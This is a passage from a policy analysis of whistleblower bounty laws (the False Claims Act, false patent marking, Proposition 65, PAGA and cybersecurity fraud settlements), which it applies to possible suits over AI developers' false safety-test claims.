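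That same year, Congress barred any suit based on information the government already had. This stopped copied suits but also blocked people who had reported a fraud before suing over it. In 1984 a federal appeals court dismissed a Medicaid fraud suit by the state of Wisconsin because Wisconsin had already reported the fraud to the federal government, as the law required. Congress amended the law again in 1986 and 2010.

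| Period | What blocked a suit | Who could lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1943 | No rule against copying | The government, which paid for facts it already had |
| 1943 to 1986 | Any information the government already had | Insiders who had reported the fraud themselves |
| 1986 to 2010 | Public disclosure, unless the relator had "direct and independent" knowledge | People who knew of the fraud only indirectly |
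| Since 2010 | Disclosure in the news media or certain federal sources, unless the relator materially adds to it or the government objects to dismissal | People who add little to what is public |

The 2010 change therefore lets the Justice Department keep an outsider's suit alive if it finds the suit useful.

### How the filters work

Many courts apply the public disclosure bar by splitting a fraud into what the company said and what was true. The bar applies if both were public, because anyone could then have inferred the fraud. If the developer posts the 99% figure online but the 91% result exists only in an internal log, the bar does not apply, and the engineer can sue without relying on the original-source exception.

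That exception matters once both halves are public, and the Supreme Court read it strictly in *Rockwell International v. United States* (2007). An engineer named James Stone had reviewed a plan to turn toxic sludge at a nuclear weapons plant into solid blocks. He predicted the blocks would fail because of a problem with the piping. They did fail, but only after he had left, and because the mix contained too little cement. A jury found the company liable. The Court held that Stone was not an original source, so the government kept the judgment and he received no share.

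A safety engineer could easily end up in Stone's position. She might warn that a filter on dangerous requests will fail, leave the company, and later learn that the filter failed for a different reason. Congress has since dropped the requirement that a whistleblower's knowledge be "direct", which should help her, but her information would still have to add something material to what was already public.

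A relator can't get around the bar by asking the government for documents. Daniel Kirk accused his former employer, the elevator company Schindler, of failing to file required reports on its employment of veterans. He relied partly on answers his wife had obtained from the Labor Department through freedom-of-information requests. In *Schindler Elevator v. Kirk* (2011), the Supreme Court held that those answers were public reports. The majority worried that people could otherwise send requests until they found a contractor that had missed some paperwork.

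The first-to-file rule prevents ten employees from each claiming a share for one fraud. But a weak suit can block a strong one while it is pending, and appeals courts disagree about whether a first complaint too vague to survive should block later ones. Because complaints start under seal, the engineer might spend months preparing her evidence without knowing that someone else had already filed.

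Frivolous suits must also meet Rule 9(b) of the federal court rules, which requires a complaint to describe the circumstances of an alleged fraud in detail, including who made the false statement, when, and why it was false. A judge can dismiss a vague complaint before the company has to hand over its records. An insider with a dated test log is well placed to meet this requirement, but the rule also defeats accurate claims by people who lack access to the proof.

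### What the dockets show

David Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, studied about 4,000 unsealed qui tam suits filed between 1986 and 2011. In *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (2012), he examined the claim that specialist lawyers file large numbers of weak cases. He found that experienced firms tended to do better than newcomers and saw little sign of the "filing mills" that critics describe.

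A second study, *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2013), looked at how the Justice Department oversees these suits. The government joined roughly a quarter of them. About 90% of the suits it joined led to a recovery, compared with about 10% of those it declined. On these figures, about 22% of all suits succeeded with the government's help and another 7 or 8% without it, so the government had declined about one in four of the successful suits.

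The first of those figures seems to have changed little. According to the Department of Justice's *FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*, the government has pursued about 22% of all qui tam suits to a recovery in recent years.

The gap between 90% and 10% overstates the weakness of declined suits. Government lawyers probably choose the better cases, but their help also makes a case easier to win. They can demand documents before active litigation begins, and the agency that paid the money is more likely to cooperate with them. After the government declines a case, the relator's lawyers may run out of money or drop it without any court deciding whether the company lied.

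Government lawyers also turn down good cases for practical reasons, such as a shortage of staff or damages too small to justify the work. In a suit over AI safeguards, a lack of technical expertise would be another reason, because few fraud lawyers could tell whether a 91% result and a 99% result came from comparable tests.

The suit against Janssen shows that relators can win a large judgment without the government. The government declined to intervene, and the relators won what Morrison Foerster describes as the largest jury verdict in the Act's history. The $1.64 billion judgment, which Janssen is appealing, accounts for about three-quarters of the record sum from declined suits in fiscal 2025.

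### The surge in filings

Engstrom's data end before the recent boom in filings. Relators filed 712 suits in fiscal 2023, according to Bureaucracy Times' *DOJ Rewrites the Rules on Whistleblower Suits* (2026). They filed 980 in fiscal 2024 and 1,297 in fiscal 2025. The Justice Department had received more than 780 for fiscal 2026 when it published a count in April, about seven months into the fiscal year.

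Many of these relators have never worked for the companies they accuse. They are "data miners", people or firms that search public data for signs of fraud. The department attributes more than 45% of all qui tam complaints since fiscal 2024 to data miners.

Excluding 45% of the roughly 3,060 suits filed since then leaves about 1,680, or some 650 a year. That is slightly fewer than the total for fiscal 2023, which probably included some suits by data miners too. The rise in filings is therefore poor evidence that more insiders are coming forward.

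Data miners looked for fraud in pandemic loans to businesses by comparing the Small Business Administration's published records of borrowers with other sources to find those who seemed ineligible. Fraud in these relief programmes has led to about 840 settlements and judgments, worth more than $850 million. However, more than three-quarters of these settlements and judgments came from cases the Justice Department had started itself, using more detailed data that the public can't see.

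The department infers that the data miners' suits succeeded less often. That may be right, but its figures don't prove it, because they leave out how many suits each side brought. If the department investigated four times as many borrowers as the data miners did, the two success rates could be the same.

Courts have also found that unusual numbers may have an innocent explanation. Integra Med Analytics, a data-mining company, analysed Medicare claims and alleged that the hospital chain Baylor Scott & White was recording unusually serious diagnoses to collect larger payments. In 2020 the Fifth Circuit upheld the dismissal of its suit. The judges thought the figures were just as consistent with a hospital that had been quicker than its rivals to follow Medicare's advice on recording diagnoses.

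### The FOCUS initiative

On April 30, 2026, the Department of Justice launched Fraud Oversight through Careful Use of Statistics (FOCUS) to identify the better data miners. The department invites data miners to meet its fraud lawyers and show that their signals reliably point to fraud. They can file without a meeting, but the department will give priority to those who have done careful work. In the department's *Civil Division Announces FOCUS Initiative for Data Miners Filing Qui Tam Complaints*, Deputy Assistant Attorney General Brenna Jenny adds that data miners should be ready to explain how they validate their findings.

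In its guidance, the department asks data miners to learn the rules of the programme they are studying, consider other explanations for what they see, and look for evidence that the company knew its claim was false. It also welcomes newcomers who use advanced AI. Issacharoff (2026), writing for Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, calls the initiative both an opportunity and a warning, because the department offers closer cooperation but holds data miners to a high standard.

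FOCUS relies on persuasion, so a data miner who ignores the advice can still file. The department then has to investigate the suit, leave the relator to pursue it, or ask a court to dismiss it.

### More dismissals by the government

According to Freedman and Keller's *DOJ Follows Through on a 2018 New Years’ Resolution*, the Justice Department rarely forced relators to drop their suits between 1986 and 2017. That changed in January 2018, when the department told its lawyers in an internal memorandum to routinely consider dismissing cases they declined. Akin Gump's *Department of Justice Memorandum Provides Guidance for Evaluating Dismissal* explains that officials reviewed every dismissal since 1986 to draw up seven factors for evaluating dismissal.

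Those factors cover all three complaints. They include lack of merit and parasitic suits, but also interference with an agency's policies, risks to classified information and the cost to the government. Several of them could apply to a suit about a model that an intelligence agency uses, even if the developer had lied.

Jenny announced in January 2026 that the dismissal power was "back". Morgan Lewis' *Commercial Litigation Branch Head Outlines DOJ Enforcement Priorities, Reinforces (c)(2)(a) Dismissal Authority* (2026) reports that, by her count, the government dismissed about six suits a year under the previous administration and had already dismissed 25 under the current one. She expected most dismissals to involve claims without merit, or allegations that were already public or under investigation.

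The size of the increase is uncertain. AGG's *60 Days and Counting* puts the historical rate at roughly 15 to 25 dismissals a year, which would make 25 fairly ordinary. National Law Review calls 25 a record and dates it to the last fiscal year, while other accounts refer to the calendar year. On any of these counts, the government dismisses only a small share of suits, since 25 is about 2% of the number filed in fiscal 2025.

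Senator Chuck Grassley, who wrote the 1986 amendments, thinks even a few dismissals can do harm. In an April letter to the department, Grassley (2026) objected to its policy of considering whether the defrauded agency supports a suit. He argued that an agency might oppose a good suit because it is embarrassed to have missed the fraud or wants to protect its decisions from scrutiny. He also argued that whistleblowers will be less willing to risk their careers if the government can end a strong case after years of work. He had earlier complained that the previous administration stopped a suit after nine years, when the relator was already gathering evidence from the other side.

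Late dismissals of that kind used to be rare. The department told Grassley in 2025 that it had found only ten cases since January 2020 in which it sought dismissal after first declining to join. In the April letter, he asked for its reasons in each of those ten cases and each of the 25, including any cost estimates and whether the agency had wanted the suit dismissed. Without those answers, nobody outside the department can tell how many of the suits were frivolous rather than merely unwelcome.

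Courts seldom make the department draw that distinction. Sidley (2026) describes a suit over a law on emergency medical care in which the department argued that the relator's legal theory was flawed and that the case would cost the government money and raise difficult questions about privileged documents. The judge required only a reasonable argument and dismissed the suit over the relator's objection. In Brook Jackson's case, the government also combined doubts about the merits with other objections. Willett notes that the dismissal ended Jackson's claims but left the government free to bring them later.

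### The Justice Manual revision

The department revised the Justice Manual on September 18, 2026, to have its lawyers evaluate every qui tam suit for possible dismissal, both when they decline a case and as the case goes on. In January, Jenny had described considering dismissal when declining a case as existing practice, so the revision partly formalises what government lawyers were already doing. Law360's *FCA Bar Debates Impact Of Updated Justice Manual* reports that lawyers in the field disagree about how much difference the revision will make.

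The revision may change how defendants behave. Paul Perkins, the former official who helped oversee it, said in a Bloomberg News interview republished by Claims Journal that it gives companies an opportunity to petition the government for dismissal. An AI developer accused of overstating its safeguards could therefore ask officials in private to seek dismissal of the suit.

The revision also covers informal guidance, such as agency bulletins and advice letters, which the department says can't create legal duties beyond those in statutes and regulations. Much of what federal agencies have published about testing AI is voluntary guidance. A relator would therefore have a weak case if she showed only that a developer had ignored the guidance, and a stronger one if the contract had made it binding or the developer had falsely certified that it complied.

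### The cost of defending a suit

Defense lawyers worry most about weak suits that the government declines but doesn't dismiss. Bantz (2026), in *With Data And AI, Whistleblowers Set Off An FCA Tidal Wave*, quotes Douglas Baruch of Morgan Lewis, who fears that well-funded relators will pursue cases based only on data alone, without the government, at a cost some companies can't afford. Others told Bantz that AI has made complaints longer and slower to rebut. Allegations that once took a paragraph now fill 10 to 20 pages with citations.

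Suppose a developer would have to spend $3 million defending itself and has a 5% chance of losing $12.5 million. Fighting the suit would cost it about $3.6 million on average, more than 80% of it for the defence, so it would save money by settling for anything less. A relator with a poor case could then collect a share of the settlement, and the developer would be punished for an honest claim.

Relators can reply that their lawyers usually work for a percentage and lose money on bad cases. If a declined suit has a 10% chance of winning $12.5 million, a 30% relator share is worth $375,000 on average. A lawyer who takes 40% of that can expect $150,000, plus any fees the court orders the developer to pay. That would not cover the cost of a trial, so the lawyer has a strong reason to drop an average declined suit and keep only stronger ones. Engstrom's finding that experienced firms did better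 fits this argument.

AI somewhat weakens Casey and Niblett's argument that the cost of suing screens out weak cases, because software that drafts a complaint in minutes removes much of the cost of filing one. It doesn't remove the cost of a trial, but a relator who hopes for an early settlement may never plan to go to trial.

The defence lawyers' evidence is mixed. Scott Marrah of Reed Smith described recent investigations in which clients received subpoenas because somebody had misread an AI analysis. In one of them the government, not a data miner, had made the mistake, so abolishing bounties would not have prevented the subpoena. That investigation appears to have ended once the client explained the data, though the client still had to respond to the subpoena.

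### What outsiders could do with published AI tests

When AI developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and known risks. Many of the tests are public benchmarks, so anyone with access to the model can rerun them. A data miner could have AI agents repeat every published safety test, compare the results with the developer's, and draft a complaint wherever they differed.

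The public disclosure bar might not stop such a suit. The developer's 99% figure would be public, but the outsider's own result would not be until she published it. If both figures were already online, the answer could depend on the court:

- The Eleventh Circuit held in 2015 that medical clinics' own websites counted as news media. On that reading, contradictory figures on a developer's website would probably bar an outsider's suit.
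- The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, allowed a patent lawyer's suit against the drug company Valeant to proceed in 2024. He had pieced together the alleged fraud from scattered public documents, including patent filings that contradicted each other. A data miner who did the same with system cards would have a better chance there.

Proving fraud would be much harder than finding a discrepancy. The outsider would be testing the current model, and the developer may have changed the model's safeguards since the agency bought it. She might also have used different settings or counted partial answers differently. Even if the developer's figure was wrong, that would not show that anyone there knew it. She probably could not see the bid either, so she would not know whether the agency had received the 99% figure. If she obtained the bid through a freedom-of-information request, it would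 count as a public disclosure under *Kirk*.

Some false test results leave traces in the data. According to Gibson Dunn, two asphalt companies agreed in February 2026 to pay $30 million over allegations about their work on federally funded roads in Ohio. They had allegedly skipped required tests and copied old data into new reports. An outsider with a set of AI test reports could also look for copied results. A developer that ran its tests properly but published only the best result would be harder to catch without an insider.

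The filters could also work against independent safety researchers. A researcher who finds that safeguards block only 91% of dangerous requests would normally publish the result at once so that customers can protect themselves. But if she does, she may lose the right to sue unless she qualifies as an original source. Telling the government first is safer, and a lawyer might advise her to stay quiet until she has filed, which would delay the disclosure the bounty was meant to encourage.

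Developers would also have a reason to publish less, because a data miner could challenge every figure in a system card with 40 detailed results but could not test a claim that the safeguards are "robust." Bounty hunters who searched shop shelves for products marked with expired patents similarly sued over the violations that were easiest to find, whether or not those did much harm.

The first-to-file rule could also hurt the engineer. If a data miner files a thin complaint about the same 99% figure a week before she does, the earlier suit might block hers for as long as it is pending, even though she has the log and the data miner is only guessing. A bounty law for AI could avoid this by letting a later relator proceed if she brings important evidence that the first one lacked, and by giving her most of the reward.

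Outsiders' claims would be less of a burden under an award programme. The SEC accepts original analysis of public information as well as inside knowledge, so a researcher with a good test could still earn a reward. If the agency had enough technical staff to tell good tips from poor ones, it would spend some time reading a poor tip, and the developer might never hear of it.

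## Earlier bounty laws outside public contracting

The FCA protects the government's own money, so its record is a limited guide to a bounty on false statements to the public. Three other American laws have rewarded private people for enforcing rules that protect consumers, competitors or workers. All three drew complaints of abuse. Congress abolished the bounty in the first, and California has rewritten parts of the other two.

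### False patent marking

From 1842 to 2011, anyone could sue a company that falsely labelled a product as patented in order to deceive the public. The plaintiff kept half the fine and the government received the rest. The plaintiff didn't have to show that the label had cost anyone money, or tell the government about the suit. This law is the closest precedent for a bounty on a false 99% figure published on a developer's website.

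For most of that time the reward was too small to attract many suits. The fine was originally $100, and in 1952 Congress replaced this with a maximum of $500 because informers rarely received more than $50. Most courts also treated a long run of false labels as a single offence, or as one offence per day or week. *The False Marking Gold Rush* (Clopton, 2024) counts only 44 suits from 2003 to 2009.

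That changed with *The Forest Group v. Bon Tool* (2009), a decision of the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears patent cases. Forest marked its construction stilts with a patent that covered only stilts with a lined clamp, which its stilts lacked. After a court ruling made this clear, Forest ordered more stilts with the same mark. The trial judge fined it $500 for one decision to mislabel. The Federal Circuit held that every stilt was a separate offence, partly because nobody would pay for patent litigation to win half of $500. Judges could still set a low fine per article, even a fraction of a penny for cheap goods. Forest eventually owed $180 for each of 38 stilts, or $6,840.

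The possible fines for mass-produced goods were absurdly large. In *Pequignot v. Solo Cup Co* (2010), a patent lawyer accused a disposable cup maker of falsely marking at least 21.7 billion articles. At $500 per article, the fine would have been almost $11 trillion, and the court remarked that the government's half could pay off 42% of the national debt. No judge would have imposed such a fine, but a company deciding whether to settle could not know how much lower the actual fine would be.

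Plaintiffs filed 661 suits in 2010, up from 18 the year before, and 292 more in 2011 before Congress intervened. Zeuli, Bell and Muirhead (2015), in *A Marked Improvement*, give a similar figure of 674 for the year after the ruling.

Few of the lawyers were specialists. Of the 24 firms that filed ten or more suits, only one had brought a false-marking case before the ruling. Lawyers and their relatives searched shop shelves for expired patent numbers, and one firm paid local high-school students to help. Many plaintiffs were companies that seem to have existed only to sue. One registered in Texas in November 2010, filed its first case four days later and went on to file 30.

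Clopton estimates from government receipts that the suits produced more than $22 million in penalties, or about $23,500 per suit filed, half of which went to the plaintiff. The typical plaintiff therefore made little from a case, and the business depended on filing many suits cheaply.

### What Solo Cup had to prove

Solo, the cup maker, won its case because the law required intent to deceive. It had learned in 2000 that it was stamping lids with the number of an expired patent. Its moulds could last 15 to 20 years and replacing them all at once would have been expensive, so on its lawyers' advice it left the number off new moulds and kept using the old ones. The Federal Circuit held that a knowingly false label creates a presumption of intent to deceive, which the company can rebut. Solo rebutted it by showing that it had followed its lawyers' advice and wanted to save money.

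An AI developer could try the same defence. Suppose it learned that the 99% figure on its website was out of date but, on a lawyer's advice, left it there until the next scheduled revision. Under the *Solo Cup* test it might escape liability, because its purpose was not to deceive anyone. The defence would be weaker under SB 53, because the statement must also be reasonable.

Solo also printed on some packaging that the product "may be covered" by patents, including on products that no patent had ever covered. The court doubted that this wording could deceive anyone, because some of the products in that packaging were patented. An AI developer could protect itself similarly by replacing "blocks 99% of dangerous requests" with "may block up to 99%".

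Plaintiffs kept suing despite the high standard of proof, and filed most of the 2011 cases at least six months after the *Solo Cup* decision. A company with a good defence still had to pay lawyers to present it, and Solo's case had taken almost three years.

### Why Congress ended the bounty

In March 2010, less than three months after *Forest Group*, Representative Darrell Issa introduced a bill to restrict the suits. General Electric's chief patent lawyer told Congress that the suits were the worst recent example of wasteful litigation. One plaintiffs' lawyer told Clopton that false marking was so common that every member of Congress probably had a company among their constituents that someone could sue. The lawyers who had brought the cases did little lobbying and had no organised group supporting them.

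The America Invents Act, a broad patent reform, ended the bounty in September 2011. Only the government can now sue for the fine, though a competitor can seek compensation for its own losses. Leaving an expired patent number on a product is no longer a violation. The Act also ended more than 200 pending suits, and the Federal Circuit upheld this in 2012, according to National Law Review.

Senator Chuck Grassley, the main defender of qui tam suits under the FCA, was among those who condemned the false-marking suits as frivolous. He evidently distinguished insiders who expose hidden fraud from outsiders who read a false patent marking on a product.

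Only nine people or companies sued over false marking in 2012, and no more than four in any of the next four years. The repeal therefore ended most private enforcement along with the abuse. Clopton counted only lawsuits, so his figures do not show whether the two years of suits made labels more accurate or whether the repeal made them less accurate.

### Proposition 65

California's Proposition 65, which voters approved in 1986, requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state has linked to cancer or reproductive harm. The penalty can reach $2,500 a day for each violation. Anyone may sue in the public interest if prosecutors have not already done so, and a successful private plaintiff keeps a quarter of the penalty.

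The state has added several checks on these suits. Before suing, an enforcer must give the business and the Attorney General 60 days' notice, with a certificate that a qualified person has reviewed the evidence. If the Attorney General thinks the case has no merit, he must tell both sides by letter, but the letter does not block the suit.

CalChamber's *Proposition 65* (2025), a position paper from California's main business lobby, uses the Attorney General's data to show how fast the settlements have grown:

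| Year | Settlements | Total paid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | more than 890 | $26.8 million | about $30,000 |
| 2024 | more than 1,300 | $101.5 million | about $78,000 |

A few very large settlements could account for much of the rise in the average. Lawyers' fees took roughly three-quarters of the money in the late 2010s, according to the Attorney General's annual summaries. The enforcer's quarter of the penalty is therefore a small part of the incentive to bring these cases. If a company pays $30,000 and $22,000 of it goes to the lawyers, the enforcer can receive at most $2,000, a quarter of the remaining $8,000.

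Enforcers tend to choose violations they can find repeatedly. Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026* (2026) reports that almost a fifth of the notices in 2025 concerned BPS, a chemical in receipt paper and thermal labels, and that two enforcers had sued hundreds of companies over it. In 2024, a single enforcer sent 143 notices to restaurants in Santa Monica over missing warnings. According to the National Law Review, five had been resolved when it reported on them, for $500 each.

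### Whether products changed

Some products did become safer. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta's list of goods whose makers reduced lead and other toxic chemicals, including infant formula, children's jewellery and artificial turf. Older examples in *Conducting evaluations of evidence that are transparent, timely* include the removal of the solvent trichloroethylene from most brands of correction fluid and of toluene from most nail polishes. Both lists come from the state that runs the law, and neither separates the effect of private suits from the effects of the government's own cases or the warning requirement. But a company has an obvious reason to change an ingredient if doing so avoids both a warning and a lawsuit.

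Warnings have also multiplied. Businesses can be sued for omitting a required warning but usually face no penalty for posting an unnecessary one, so the safe course is to warn about everything. CalChamber argues that this leads consumers to ignore warnings about real hazards. In 2025 a federal judge held that the state could not require cancer warnings for acrylamide in food, because scientists disagree about the risk, and the state appealed. In June 2026 the Attorney General conceded that required cancer warnings for diethanolamine, an ingredient in some cosmetics, violate the First Amendment. By then enforcers had filed more than 100 lawsuits over the ingredient.

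Some settlements did not benefit the public. Bonta objected to one with the tuna company Bumble Bee, arguing that it would have let exposure to the chemical rise significantly without any warning. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) describes many private suits as attempts to win quick settlements with ample legal fees, although it notes that they often concern real violations.

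The legislature responded with AB 2577, which became law in September 2026 (text reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 2577*, 2026). Judges may approve a settlement only if it serves the public interest. If the Attorney General objects to the lawyers' fees, a judge can approve the rest of the settlement and decide the fees separately. The Act presumes that a settlement serves the public interest if it adds a required warning where there was none, so it will do little about excessive warnings.

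An AI bounty would need a similar rule. Otherwise a developer could pay the person who sued and her lawyer but leave the 99% figure online.

### The Private Attorneys General Act

California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) has let employees sue for labour-law penalties on the state's behalf since 2004. The legislature passed it because state agencies lacked the staff to enforce the labour code. An employee must first notify the state, which can investigate the complaint but usually leaves the lawsuit to the employee.

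The standard penalty is $100 per worker per pay period. If an employer with 200 workers and 26 pay periods a year makes the same error on every payslip, the penalty for one year is:

200 workers × 26 pay periods × $100 = $520,000

Before 2024, the state took 75% of the penalty and the affected workers shared the rest. In this example, each worker would have received $650, including the one who sued. Her lawyer could separately recover fees from the employer, and so had far more to gain from the suit than she did.

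Risk & Insurance's *Class Action Settlements Exceed $40 Billion for Third Year in a Row* reports that employees filed 11 notices under California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA) in 2006 and a record 9,464 in 2024. Both penalties and arbitration agreements contributed to the increase. Many employers make staff sign arbitration agreements that rule out class actions, but courts long allowed PAGA claims to go ahead anyway, so lawyers used them as a substitute.

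Employers complained that the law punished harmless payroll errors as heavily as real underpayment. An employee who had suffered one violation could also sue over other violations that had affected only her colleagues, so lawyers could turn a small grievance into a company-wide claim. Unions and workers' advocates replied that without PAGA many violations would go unpunished. Business groups put a measure to replace the law on the November 2024 ballot but withdrew it after the legislature agreed to a compromise that summer.

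The reform made four main changes:

- An employee can generally sue only over the kinds of violation she suffered herself.
- An employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a notice pays at most 15% of the penalty, and one that does so within 60 days afterwards pays at most 30%.
- Employers have more opportunities to correct violations early, and penalties for minor payslip errors are lower.
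- Workers receive 35% of the penalty instead of 25%.

In the example, an employer that had audited its payroll and corrected its mistakes would now owe no more than $78,000. This reduction resembles the FCA's discount for companies that report themselves, but it is much larger and rewards prevention as well as self-reporting.

CalChamber's *PAGA Reforms Already Delivering Positive Results* (2025) says settlements have become faster, suits narrower and compliance audits more frequent. Its evidence is a report by four employment-law firms, and CalChamber had lobbied for changes to the law. The record number of notices in 2024 is not good evidence against the reform either, because the reform covered only notices filed from mid-June onwards.

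### What the three laws had in common

| Feature | False marking, 2009 to 2011 | Proposition 65 | PAGA before the reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty counted by | Article | Violation and day | Worker and pay period |
| Who could sue | Anyone | Anyone | An employee affected by at least one violation |
| Government's power over a weak suit | None | Could object but not block it | Could investigate first |
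| Typical evidence | An expired patent number | A laboratory test or missing sign | Payslips and time records |

With only three laws, it is hard to tell which feature did the most damage. The false marking law is the best clue because only one of its features changed. For decades, strangers could sue without the government over a label that anyone could check, but they rarely did. Suits increased sharply when the court began applying the fine to each article.

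Legislators could easily avoid that mistake in an AI bounty by defining a violation as one false statement, however many people read it. SB 53 does not say how to count violations. If California let private people sue under it, someone would eventually argue that showing the 99% figure to a million users was a million separate violations at $1 million each, or $1 trillion in total. *Forest Group* shows that a court can accept such an argument long after a law passes. But the penalty for one statement would have to be large, since almost nobody sued over the old $500 fine.

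A bounty could also require inside knowledge. Under PAGA, working for the company did not guarantee such knowledge, because an employee who finds an error on her own payslip has not uncovered anything hidden. A better rule, much like the FCA's original-source test, would require the plaintiff to have provided important information that the public could not get. This rule would exclude some outside researchers who are good at testing models.

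A public agency could also screen suits, as the Justice Department already does under the FCA. Proposition 65 shows that the agency needs the power to stop a suit, not just criticise it. Because the government may also be the developer's customer, legislators could let officials end a suit only for lack of merit and require them to explain their decision.

The hardest feature to avoid is that technical errors are easy to prove. Software can find small discrepancies in published test results as easily as a shopper can find an expired patent number. Giving developers 60 days to correct a figure before anyone could sue would remove many trivial cases. But it would also let a dishonest developer lie until someone noticed, so the grace period should not apply when a developer knew the figure was false.

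## Settlements over false cybersecurity claims

Lawsuits over false cybersecurity claims are a better guide to what a bounty could do about AI safety claims than lawsuits over expired patent numbers, which a stranger can spot in a shop. In both cybersecurity and AI safety, a supplier vouches for technical protections that customers can't easily inspect, and the supplier's own engineers know whether those protections are in place.

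Defence contractors that handle sensitive information must follow a list of security controls published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Since November 2020 they have also had to score themselves against the list and report the result to the Pentagon. A contractor with every control in place scores 110, and missing controls lower the score, to a minimum of −203. The Pentagon sometimes sends its own assessors, but otherwise has to rely on the score the contractor reports.

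If a contractor knows that it hasn't met these requirements and bills the government anyway, the Justice Department treats the bills as false claims.

### The Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative

Only two such cases had become public before late 2021, according to whistleblower.law's *Uptick in FCA Settlements Underscores that Cybersecurity Compliance is a DOJ Priority*. One of them, against the network equipment maker Cisco, took eight years to settle.

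On October 6, 2021, the Justice Department announced the Civil Cyber-Fraud Initiative and encouraged whistleblowers to come forward. Arnold & Porter's *Cyber FCA Tracker* lists the initiative's three targets as knowingly providing deficient security products or services, misrepresenting security practices, and violating duties to monitor and report breaches. The equivalents for an AI developer would be selling a model with defective safeguards, misreporting a test, and hiding an incident.

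The policy outlasted the administration that created it, although Mayer Brown's *False Claims Act Enforcement* (2026) notes that the department no longer uses the name. The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments* reports that it recovered more than $52 million in nine cybersecurity settlements in fiscal 2025. These recoveries had more than tripled in each of the past two years but still made up less than 1% of the year's $6.8 billion FCA total.

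Brenna Jenny, the department official who announced the return of the dismissal power, said in January 2026 that these cases are about misrepresentations, "not about data breaches." The same approach would suit AI safety claims, because they can be false long before anyone is hurt.

### Eleven settlements

The table lists settlements announced from October 2024 to November 2026. The second column describes the government's allegations, except where a company admitted the facts.

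| Defendant and date | False statement or claim | Amount | Relator and share | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penn State, October 2024 | Billed on 15 contracts without all the required controls | $1.25 million | Chief information officer of a research lab, $250,000 (20%) | None alleged |
| Health Net, February 2025 | Certified that it met the security terms of a military health contract | $11.2 million | No relator | None alleged |
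| MORSECORP, March 2025 | Reported a score of 104 and left it in place after a consultant found −142 | $4.6 million | Head of security, $851,000 (18.5%) | None reported |
| Raytheon and Nightwing, May 2025 | Billed on 29 defence contracts without the required security | $8.4 million | Former director of engineering, $1.51 million (18%) | None alleged |
| Illumina, July 2025 | Said its gene-sequencing software met security standards | $9.8 million | Former product director, $1.9 million (19%) | None reported |
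| Aero Turbine and Gallant Capital, July 2025 | Billed the Air Force without the required controls | $1.75 million | No relator | No hack, but a firm in Egypt got improper access to Air Force information |
| Georgia Tech, September 2025 | Reported a score of 98 for a "fictitious" computer system | $875,000 | Two former members of the cybersecurity team, $201,250 (23%) | None alleged at the lab |
| Swiss Automation, December 2025 | Caused false claims by leaving drawings of military parts unprotected | $421,234 | Former quality control manager | None alleged |
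| LOGZONE, June 2026 | Reported a score of 110 when the Pentagon's assessors found −170 | $507,144 | No relator | None alleged |
| Honeywell Aerospace, September 2026 | Billed while one of its networks lacked required controls | $2.04 million | Former employee, $375,823 (18%) | None alleged |
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, November 2026 | Billed despite unsafe cloud storage and missing security plans | $13 million | Former director of cybersecurity, $2.35 million (18%) | None alleged |

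The IT company Hill ASC agreed in July 2025 to pay at least $14.75 million over its billing on a federal contract (Department of Justice, *Maryland IT Company Agrees to Pay $14.75M to Resolve Alleged False Claims*, 2025). Inside Government Contracts' *Recent Cybersecurity FCA Settlement Demonstrates Heightened FCA Risk to Government Contractors* (2025) counts this as a cybersecurity case, but Smoak (2026), in *ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace to Pay Record $13M*, leaves it out when calling the ILC Dover settlement the largest of its kind in the past two years.

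The department probably counts the Hill settlement too. The seven settlements in the table from fiscal 2025 add up to about $37.9 million, and adding Hill brings the total to $52.6 million, close to the official figure. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* with Hill names no relator. If Hill belongs in the total, cases without a known whistleblower produced more than half of the year's cybersecurity settlement money.

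Those cases began in different ways. Health Net's began with a government investigation. Aero Turbine and its private equity owner reported themselves and got credit for cooperating, according to the Department of Justice's *California Defense Contractor and Private Equity Firm Agree to Pay $1.75M*. LOGZONE, a small logistics company, gave itself a perfect score in October 2021, but the Pentagon's assessors scored it at −170 in February 2024. Crowell & Moring's *Logged Out* (2026) points out that existing audits can now lead directly to fraud cases. A government body that tested AI models itself could catch some false claims in the same way, without paying a bounty.

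Audits don't help much if only the company sees the results. Health Net allegedly ignored warnings from outside security auditors as well as its own audit department. The licensed auditors in the draft Great American AI Act would be far more useful if they had to report bad results to the government.

The Swiss Automation case shows that the FCA can reach suppliers further down a supply chain. The company made parts for defence contractors, which then billed the government. The Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* says the government accused Swiss Automation of causing false claims. O'Melveny warned that AI vendors without their own federal contracts face the same risk.

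### MORSECORP's score

MORSECORP, a technology company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, earned nearly all its revenue from defence work. On January 21, 2021, it reported a security score of 104 to the Pentagon, six points below the maximum. The Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2025) with the company describes what followed with unusual precision.

In May 2022 MORSECORP hired a consultant to check its security. On July 27 the consultant told the company that its score was −142 and that only about 22% of the controls were fully in place. Some of the gaps could have let an intruder exploit the network or steal defence information. MORSECORP had also used an outside email host for more than four years without making sure the host met the Pentagon's security requirements.

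MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the Pentagon's database. Kevin Berich, its head of security, filed a qui tam suit in January 2023, and the government served a subpoena on March 9. On June 15, nearly 11 months after the consultant's report, the company replaced the 104 with a new score of 57. It never posted the consultant's score of −142, and it went on to report 82 that October and 110 in May 2024.

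MORSECORP may have believed its score of 104 when it first reported it, but it can't have believed it after July 2022. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* describes the case as the first FCA settlement based on a contractor's failure to update its score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one. An AI developer could similarly report 99% honestly, find 91% in a later test, and go on billing the agency without correcting the figure. However, the Pentagon's rules required a current score, so a developer whose contract didn't require current test results would have a better defence.

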